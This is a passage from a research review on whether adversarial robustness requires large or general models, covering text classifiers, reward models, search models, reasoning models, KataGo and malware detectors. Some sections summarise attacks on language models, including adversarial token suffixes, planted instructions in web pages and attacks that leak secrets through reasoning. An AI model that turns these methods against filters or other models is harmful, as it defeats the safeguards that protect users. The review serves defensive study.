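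The study included no standard models for comparison, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings models closer to people. In earlier work that Reznik and colleagues describe, Golan and colleagues (2020) compared robust networks with standard ones on small images, and people tended to agree more with the robust network. But adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images close to its training images. Farther away, a model can meet the robustness requirement and still put the boundary between two classes in a place that makes no sense to people.

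Robust image models provide visual features that transfer to new tasks, but people still have to supply the rest of each task. An adversarially trained ImageNet network cannot name aircraft until someone trains a new output layer on labelled pictures of aircraft. Every task in these experiments involved recognising or locating things in images, which is far short of general cognition. A developer who makes a narrow image service robust may find its features somewhat easier to reuse, but the service itself gains no new abilities.

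## Text classifiers from 8 million to 14 billion parameters

A spam filter is closer to the narrow services in Drexler's proposal than an image classifier is, and it faces real attackers. Howe and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a classifier has to be large to withstand attacks. They varied model size by a factor of about 1,500 and kept the tasks, training data and attacks the same.

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a series of ten language models with the same design and training text. As classifiers, these models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The team trained each one for three passes over 20,000 examples of a task. They repeated some experiments with Qwen2.5, a newer family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens of text, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. The Qwen2.5 models in the study have between 500 million and 14 billion parameters.

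There were six tasks. For the smallest and largest model of each family, the table gives the lowest clean accuracy across training runs:

| Task | Question | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
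| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Do these two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% | not tested | not tested |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

The spam row matters most. The smallest model classifies 98.0% of unaltered emails correctly, and the largest gets only one more email in a hundred right. Without attackers, an email provider would have little reason to pay for a model 1,500 times the size. If the small filter turned out to be much easier to fool, attackers would be the provider's main reason to use a large model.

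As in the team's 2024 study, the attacker may only append a short string of tokens. One attack tries random tokens. A stronger one uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so running it longer makes it more effective. A third searches without gradients. The results below come from the gradient attack unless another is named.

### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, larger models were not reliably more robust, and the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam and not clearly on Helpful.

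Gleave (2024), who co-wrote the study, discussed an earlier version of it in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. On a task like spam, attack success fell from around 90% to 10%, but this took a thousandfold increase in model size, which he called "really quite inefficient".

A few lines of ordinary code could solve PasswordMatch and WordLength perfectly, and would ignore anything an attacker added after the second word. For these two tasks, the smallest robust system is far smaller than any language model, and its robustness comes from being unable to respond to the extra text. (Some malware detectors use the same idea.)

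Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on refusing harmful requests, which is not a classification task. Here robustness increased with each step up in model size. They think this is because the chat models had already had safety training, from which larger models learn more per example. The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that size protected strongly against attacks that need a lot of computation, but only slightly against attacks that need little.

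Spending more on the attack had a much more regular effect than enlarging the model. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attacker's computation, the measurements lie close to a straight line of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. If a is 1, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten. A success rate of 1% would rise to about 9% with ten times the computation, and to about 50% with a hundred times. So a low success rate at one level of computation is only weak evidence that an attacker using more would also rarely succeed.

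Attacks usually succeeded less often against larger models, and extra computation raised their success rate less. This holds even after dividing the attacker's computation by the model's pretraining computation, which adjusts for each attack step taking more computation on a larger model. There were exceptions, such as on spam, where the gradient-free attack gained more from extra computation against larger models.

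### Adversarial training works at every size

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current model, and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training set, at most 800 of them attacked.
3. Train the model on these examples, then begin the next round with a stronger attack.

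The attack grew from 8 steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, including the one with 7.6 million parameters. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training of image models usually lowers it.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to become equally robust. But each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total. To keep total computation similar, the team gave the largest Pythia model 5 rounds, with 1,000 newly attacked examples, and the smallest 60 rounds, with 12,000. Large and small models improved at about the same rate from wherever they started, so adversarial training preserved any advantage that size had given but didn't increase it.

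*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the cost more precisely, using the same schedule of rounds and attack steps. Its target was an attack success rate of at most 10% against a 128-step attack, with clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. For a model with N parameters, the computation needed to reach the target grew as

$$N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times the size therefore costs about four times as much to make robust. Pretraining on a fixed amount of text costs ten times as much, so adversarial training takes up a shrinking share of the pretraining budget, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. An organisation that has already paid to pretrain a large model can make it robust for comparatively little. A developer who downloads a free model and pays only for the adversarial training does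 better with a small one.

These experiments weaken the claim that robustness requires a larger model, since a tiny classifier became as robust as a huge one against the attack it was trained on. They provide less evidence about generality, because even the smallest classifier began as a model trained on varied text. Howe and colleagues didn't train a classifier on email alone, so their results don't show whether the small one needed the varied text.

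### When the attacker does something new

A real spammer might not put the odd tokens at the end, so Howe and colleagues tested how well robustness carried over to attacks that differed from the one used in training.

Models trained against the gradient attack also resisted the weaker gradient-free attack, which differed only in its search method, and model size made no difference. Training on random tokens, the weakest attack, prepared models poorly for the gradient attack. It cut that attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped large models less. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model reached the 10% target after training on random tokens.

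Changing the place of the tokens separated the sizes. When the attacker inserted them nine tenths of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly with further training, or stopped improving. The size needed seems to depend on the task, because the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model coped with the new position on spam but not on the harder Harmless task. When the attacker put the tokens at the very beginning, no model was reliably robust, whatever its size. (That test was expensive, so the team ran it only once per model.)

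This is better evidence for large models than the earlier experiments, because attackers do change their methods. But the models had been trained against attacks only at the end of the text. A developer could train a small filter on attacks in all three places, and the study doesn't show how well it would perform.

### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also compared what the two sides pay. For each Pythia model, they plotted the computation spent on adversarial training, C, against the computation an attacker needs per email to succeed 2% of the time, A. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points for each model lie near a straight line with slope s, so

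$$A \propto C^{\,s}$$

A slope of 1 would mean that whenever the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must also double its computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. All the measured slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation raises the amount the attacker needs by only 41%. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, while the attacker needs only 32 times as much. If both sides keep doubling their computation, attacks succeed increasingly often. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

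However, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, which favors the defender. A larger model takes more computation to train against an attack of a given number of steps, but each step also takes the attacker more computation. If a defender moves to a larger model and uses four times as much computation for adversarial training, and the attacker then needs six times as much, the defender gains, even though the slope for each single model is below 1. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the lines keep shifting as models grow, attacking will eventually take more computation than defending.

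That is an extrapolation, and the horizontal axis leaves out most of the compute a large model needs. It includes adversarial training, which in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but omits pretraining itself and running the model on every email. The vertical axis understates the compute a spammer would need, because the attacker in this study optimises a new string for each email and fails 98% of the time, while the defender trains only once. Reusing one string on many emails would take much less compute, but the team didn't test that.

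In his 2024 talk, Gleave was less hopeful about scale. He said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers, and that larger models didn't change the balance much, because they are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. The point about value applies to general assistants but not to spam filters, since a spammer gains the same from getting an email through regardless of the filter's size.

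### Reward models and search engines

Later work on other text models also found that increasing size alone does not reliably improve robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. A reward model does one narrow job under constant pressure, because training reinforces any answer it scores too highly.

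They took three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, none of which had any known adversarial training. In the first three attacks, an automated search made up to 512 small edits to a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The fourth inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and counted as a success if the score went up. The table gives attack success rates:

| Parameters | Typos and word shuffles | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Irrelevant sentence |
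|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust against the three editing attacks, and the 8-billion model was within about 2 points of the 1-billion model. There was only one model of each size, so the 3-billion model's lead may be due to chance in training. But if size strongly improved robustness, the 8-billion model should have clearly outperformed the 1-billion model.

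Training mattered more. Tamber and colleagues built their own 3-billion-parameter reward model, and strong training against typos and word shuffles cut that attack's success rate from 93.3% to 29.7%. As with the spam filters, the protection was uneven. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter search model against word swaps did not make it more resistant to inserted sentences, which raised its scores about a fifth of the time. Training it on several kinds of attack together cut that figure to 0.32% and also made the editing attacks harder, without making the model worse at search. So a developer can make a small model robust to a wider range of attacks by including more kinds of attack in its training.

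Their results also show that a low attack success rate can depend on how limited the search was. The success rate against one retrieval model trained against typos was 9.3% when the search was limited to 128 steps, but 78.0% with 512 steps and a broader search. Some of that increase comes from a larger perturbation budget, because each step edits the text again. Howe's attacker could never change more than a few tokens, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable, but "below 5%" in that study also refers to attacks of a particular length.

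Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, looked for a formula. Dense retrieval is a search method that turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages closest to the query. The attacker swaps words in a passage for synonyms to push it up the ranking. The team trained models with 0.5 to 82 million parameters and measured the loss on attacked passages. With standard training, the losses were too erratic to fit. After adversarial training, they followed

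$$L = \left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{1.14} + 0.22$$

where N is the number of parameters and M a constant. Doubling the model's size removes a little over half of the loss above the floor of 0.22. A similar formula for the number of training examples has an exponent of 0.80, so doubling the data removes about 43% of the reducible loss. The fit is closer for data (R² of 0.995, where 1 is perfect) than for size (0.908). This matches the pattern in Howe's study, where size had an erratic effect until the models had seen attacks.

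Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on data, while ordinary search quality depends more on model size. Much of their evidence concerns unfamiliar kinds of documents, with no attacker. But in the fits for adversarially trained models, the loss under attack falls faster with model size than the loss on ordinary queries does, and slightly more slowly with data. They also found that continually adjusting the balance between clean and attacked examples during training could help as much as making the model or dataset several times larger. For a narrow service, this is cheaper than using a bigger model.

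### Corrupted examples in the prompt

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make the most favourable case for size. They studied in-context learning, as Kumano did, but their attacker changes the task itself and not just the new input. For a simplified transformer with one layer, they proved that the error under attack is at most

$$\text{clean error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

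plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. Here ρ is the strength of the attack, d the number of input dimensions, N the number of examples in the prompt and m a measure of the width of the transformer's attention mechanism. If only a fixed increase in error is acceptable, the attack strength that the model is guaranteed to withstand grows as √m, so four times the width doubles it. This is an upper limit on the error. It gives wider models a better guarantee, but it doesn't prove that narrow ones fail.

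They also tested 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model labelled texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some of them mislabelled. The "safe radius" is the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stays above 70%. For Qwen2.5 models with eight examples, the safe radius rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, it was 0.60 at 3 billion and 0.57 at 7 billion.

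These figures are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues flipped at most half of the labels, so values above 0.5 must be extrapolations. Once most of the labels are wrong, a model that still gives the right answers is relying on what it had already learned about unsafe text, not on the examples. They also report that models with less than 70% clean accuracy have almost no robustness, and call 70% accuracy a prerequisite. But a model that starts below 70% has a safe radius near zero by definition. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only inputs that the model got right before the attack.

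The threat also applies only to general models. A spam filter with fixed parameters doesn't learn its task from examples in the prompt, so an attacker has no such examples to corrupt.

### Longer reasoning as a substitute for size

Another way to use computation is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring an attacker's passage that pushed for a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In most settings, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned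 for longer.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between took about the same number of attempts. Attacks that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning failed in several cases:

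- When the rules were ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmful and harmless uses, attackers could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. Extra reasoning gave little protection.
- Some attacks made the model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview.
- Unusually long reasoning was often unproductive. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than in typical ones.
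- On images altered to fool another company's model, more reasoning reduced attack success only from 46% to 39%, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out.

McDonald and colleagues argue that a model must already be somewhat robust before extra computation can help, because it can't apply a rule to an input that it misreads. They attacked three versions of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, and added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The instruction made the version built on ΔCLIP, which had the most adversarial training, much harder to attack. It made no clear difference to the version with a FARE encoder, and the ordinary version became easier to attack. A 20-billion-parameter model likewise gained little from longer reasoning until the team adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. Reasoning seems to supplement adversarial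 training more than replace it.

The benefit of longer reasoning doesn't require a very large model. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested public models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

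The result reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning, because a longer text has more chances to contain something the attacker wants, such as a secret password. If each token carries a risk p, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

A risk of one in 10,000 per token becomes a total risk of 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the tests with planted instructions, the share of cases in which one 14-billion-parameter model kept its reasoning free of the attacker's material fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal, since an instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm.

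Reasoning is the resource in these studies most closely tied to generality. Howe's classifiers map text directly to one of two labels and cannot use more time. A filter that reasons has to keep the language model's ability to write, follow instructions and tell the email provider's rules from the spammer's text, so it is a general model used for a narrow job. None of these studies compared such a filter with a small, adversarially trained one on the same task, so it is unknown whether the reasoning filter would be harder to fool.

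## Go programs: superhuman at one game and still beatable by a trick

The best Go programs play only Go, and they play it at a superhuman level, but people have beaten them with a trick that an amateur could easily defend against. An attacker may fool a small text classifier because the classifier isn't very good at its task, but lack of skill doesn't explain the Go programs' losses.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and much of the skill in the game is judging which groups are alive.

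### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). KataGo then uses tree search to explore possible continuations, adding one position at a time. The number of positions it adds per move is its number of visits. From a position x, the search steps to the move c with the highest

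$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, π(c) is the policy's probability for c, S is the number of positions examined so far from a given point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions so far. The second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

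It learned by playing against itself, training its policy to imitate the results of the search and its value estimate to predict the winner. Both sides always try to win, so one might expect this training to remove any weakness that is easy to exploit.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacker program to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started with random weights against an early version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

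Training the first attacker took 20 GPU-days on V100 chips, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The team then hard-coded a rule that stops KataGo from passing until it is safe, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

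Training a new attacker against the patched program produced a different trick. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search, 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used 10 million. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

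This attacker's training took 2,223 GPU-days, which the team estimates is about 14% of KataGo's. Its network has a million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million, and it loses to human amateurs. A person can defend against it by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, playing without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

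Without such a trick, even the best human players need a head start to win. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But Shin had two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

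Starting in December 2022, KataGo's training run began 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. KataGo soon resisted the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others:

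- **Known positions.** KataGo's training run kept adding examples of successful attacks, which grew to a few tenths of a percent of its practice games.
- **Repeated rounds.** For nine rounds, the team trained a defender against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against that defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
- **A different architecture.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. The team replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch through self-play. With heavy search it played at the level of a top professional.

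The table shows how often new attackers won. The last column compares their total training computation with the defender's, counting the training of any earlier attacker they were built from. Dashes mark search levels with no exact figure in the paper.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
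| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, "atari" version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, "stalling" version | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the original attacker to it took 409 GPU-days. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, adapting an older attacker took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

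Each defence worked well against attacks included in its training. After KataGo's training included examples of the December 2023 attacks, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. As with text classifiers, the defences worked poorly against modified attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become robust if developers could find new attacks with less computation and train against many more of them. That would require more varied Go data, but not knowledge of other subjects.

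The experiments provide less evidence about size. The team enlarged the transformer from 8 to 15 and then 29 million parameters. After each switch, its vulnerability to the original attacker dropped briefly because the new network was still untrained, then returned. Vulnerability also grew as the program became better at ordinary Go, so more skill doesn't automatically bring robustness. But a fourfold range of sizes is too narrow to rule out that a much larger network would help.

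### What more search repairs

More search nearly eliminated the atari and stalling attacks. It was much less effective against the strongest ring attacks, partly because the search relies on the network that is making the mistake. If the network rates every continuation as almost certainly won, the move that would save the ring looks no better than the others, and the search explores it only because of the second term of the formula. For an untried move, that term grows with the square root of the number of visits. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million takes about 2,400 times as much search but increases the term only about 49 times.

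Unlimited search would eventually find the right move, but 10 million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search also can't correct the network for the next game. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describes an experimental feature from October 2025 that carries some discoveries back to earlier positions, but only after someone leads KataGo to the blind spot. If a user steps through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, KataGo becomes more likely to find that move when the user steps back.

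### Counting liberties around a ring

In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu proposed an explanation for the weakness. A convolutional network can count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, one step per layer. This works if the group has a beginning and an end, or branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties again.

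For example, a ring of 20 stones outlining a square six points wide might have three liberties in all. After 40 steps, the liberty totals have gone around the ring twice in each direction. Adding the totals that reach a stone from both sides gives 12 liberties instead of three, so a group in serious danger looks safe.

Wu found that KataGo's error disappears when he edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. Clear differences first appeared in a few channels of layer 26, and training on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way. These results locate part of the problem but don't show what the network computes there. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea.

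He also estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand natural games, so self-play does little to train the network to use a better method. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, another player suggested training KataGo on a board whose opposite edges join, where rings are more common.

The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the whole cause. The writer Gwern, who had suspected convolution, conceded this in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the three defences. Architecture may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. The original attacker won 24% of its games against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, all the games began from 24 prepared positions,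 and the team didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, the test that the other defences failed.

### A missing algorithm or missing reasoning?

To a human player, all the ring attacks are the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. KataGo had to learn the variants separately. This suggests that people have a general procedure for judging whether a group is alive and that KataGo lacks it. But a procedure can be general in the sense that it works for groups of every shape, without being any use outside Go. Counting liberties correctly takes only three steps:

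1. Start at one stone and visit every connected stone of the same colour, marking each so as not to visit it twice.
2. Put every empty point next to these stones on a list, unless it is already there.
3. Count the points on the list.

Any Go program needs this method or an equivalent to know when to remove captured stones. Wu argues that the method requires remembering which points have already been visited, and that this is harder for the network to learn than passing totals along.

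Developers have already given KataGo other narrow procedures. The rule against early passing uses an exact calculation of which areas are safe. KataGo's network also receives a precomputed marker for stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long zigzag chase that similar networks often misjudge. Neither addition lets KataGo do anything besides play Go.

A correct liberty count would not settle every question of life and death, though. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, note that exact solvers for Go exist only for special cases, such as small boards and certain endgame puzzles. In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit. It expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. If there are many such unrelated mistakes, developers would have to find and fix them one by one.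 A person can work out what went wrong after a single loss, and doing so may take more general reasoning than playing Go. In Drexler's proposal, a separate development service could do that work while the Go program stayed narrow.

The comparison with people is also uneven. Amateurs beat the attackers, but those attackers had trained against KataGo. Nobody has trained an attacker for thousands of GPU-days against a human player who doesn't learn from losing, so human robustness to that kind of attack is unknown.

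Three experiments would help to decide between the explanations:

- Developers could give the network an exact liberty count for every group and train new attackers against it. If these attackers needed far more computation, a missing algorithm was probably the main problem. If they quickly found unrelated tricks that also survived heavy search, it wasn't.
- They could train KataGo on rings of some sizes and shapes and test it on others. Success on the new ones would show that a narrow network can learn the general rule from Go alone.
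- They could attack a general model that plays Go about as well as KataGo, using the same methods and computation. If it held up much better, that would be evidence that broader reasoning helps.

The evidence slightly favours a missing algorithm as the explanation. In the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, every attack that still won often at 65,536 visits used a ring. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer are ring attacks too. None of these studies tested a general model, so they provide no direct evidence that one would be more robust.

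On small boards, KataGo may be both narrow and robust. The new attackers' tricks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11 points, and Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, with KataGo finding most of the best opening lines. The attackers trained little on small boards, so a more determined attempt might succeed. But when a task is small enough for a program to do almost perfectly, an attacker has few mistakes to find.

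## Malware and code detectors: restricting the model compared with enlarging it

A malware detector has to judge programs written after its training ended, so it can't come as close to perfection as KataGo may on a small board. But its developers can make it immune to an entire kind of attack by limiting what it can compute. The rounding step in Schmidt and colleagues' binary problem protected against small changes to each coordinate in this way, and some malware detectors protect against changes of any size. These detectors are the strongest case against the idea that robustness requires a larger or more general model, because they become robust by being less expressive.

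Restricted detectors resist attacks that add harmless-looking content. Deleting parts of a malicious program may break it, but its author can freely add unused material. If a detector has learned that certain material is typical of legitimate software, adding enough of it will outweigh the evidence of harm.

### A score that can only rise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, described each Windows program by yes-or-no features, such as whether it imports a particular software library. They trained a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature changes from no to yes.

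Suppose the classifier f flags every program that scores at least t, and it flags a program with features x. An attacker who can only add features can only produce an x′ that is at least as large as x in every position, so

$$f(x')\;\ge\;f(x)\;\ge\;t$$

and the classifier flags the altered program too. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. There is no perturbation budget either, since the attacker may add as much as they like.

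For example, take three features: the program changes many files, it starts whenever the computer does, and it has a help menu. An ordinary linear classifier might give them weights of 2, 2 and −3, and flag any program that scores 3 or more. A monotone linear classifier can't use negative weights, so it might use 2, 2 and 0:

| Program | Changes many files | Starts with the computer | Has a help menu | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
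|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Malware with a help menu added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Legitimate backup program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Adding a help menu to the malware makes the ordinary classifier miss it, but the monotone classifier still detects it. The monotone classifier also wrongly flags the backup program. It can't avoid this error while still catching the disguised malware, because the two programs have identical values for these features and any classifier that uses only these features must give them the same label.

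A monotone classifier can still use evidence that a program is legitimate, as long as attackers can't fake it. Malware authors can easily strip a digital signature from a program but can't easily get one from a trusted company. Incer and colleagues therefore set a feature to 1 when a given company's signature is missing. If the example had such a feature with a weight of 3, both versions of the malware would score 7 and the signed backup program would score 4. A threshold of 5 would then separate the malware from the backup program.

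The team examined all 13 categories of features in an earlier detector to determine what an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They dropped features that an attacker could change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They rewrote others to make them monotone, for instance by replacing a count of opened files with a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

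### What the guarantee costs

Incer and colleagues trained their classifiers on programs scanned before a certain date and tested them on programs scanned just afterwards. On average over five dates, the ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware, with false alarms on 0.9% of legitimate programs. The monotone classifier detected 61.9%, with false alarms on 1.0%. They call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. The ordinary classifier used twice as many features, so the comparison doesn't separate the loss due to the monotone rule from the loss due to the dropped features.

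They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one did. These are the results for one of the five dates:

| Detector | False alarms | Malware detected, no attack | Malware detected whatever the attacker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 73.7% | no guarantee |
| Monotone | 1.10% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Both together | 1.10% | 72.9% | 55.9% |

The guaranteed share is lower for the pair than for the monotone classifier alone because the two must split the allowance for false alarms.

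The guarantee covers only the changes that Incer and colleagues judged to be easy for an attacker. Microsoft likewise explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. A malware author could do that by getting the same effect without a telltale library. Incer and colleagues assumed this would usually take too much effort, but that assumption becomes weaker as tools for rewriting programs improve. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the training data.

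Much of the lost accuracy turns out to depend on the design of the model. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared ordinary and monotone versions of several detectors on 224,965 Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is a perfect score. In the attack, a program with full knowledge of the detector added up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps:

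| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotone F1 | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets, the team's own detector, processes each feature of an app separately. A small network turns each feature into 200 numbers, and for each of the 200 positions the detector keeps only the largest number that any feature produced. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. The detector then adds them up with non-negative weights, so adding a feature can't lower its output either. This makes the detector monotone without restricting the small network, whereas the standard neural network is monotone only if all its weights are non-negative.

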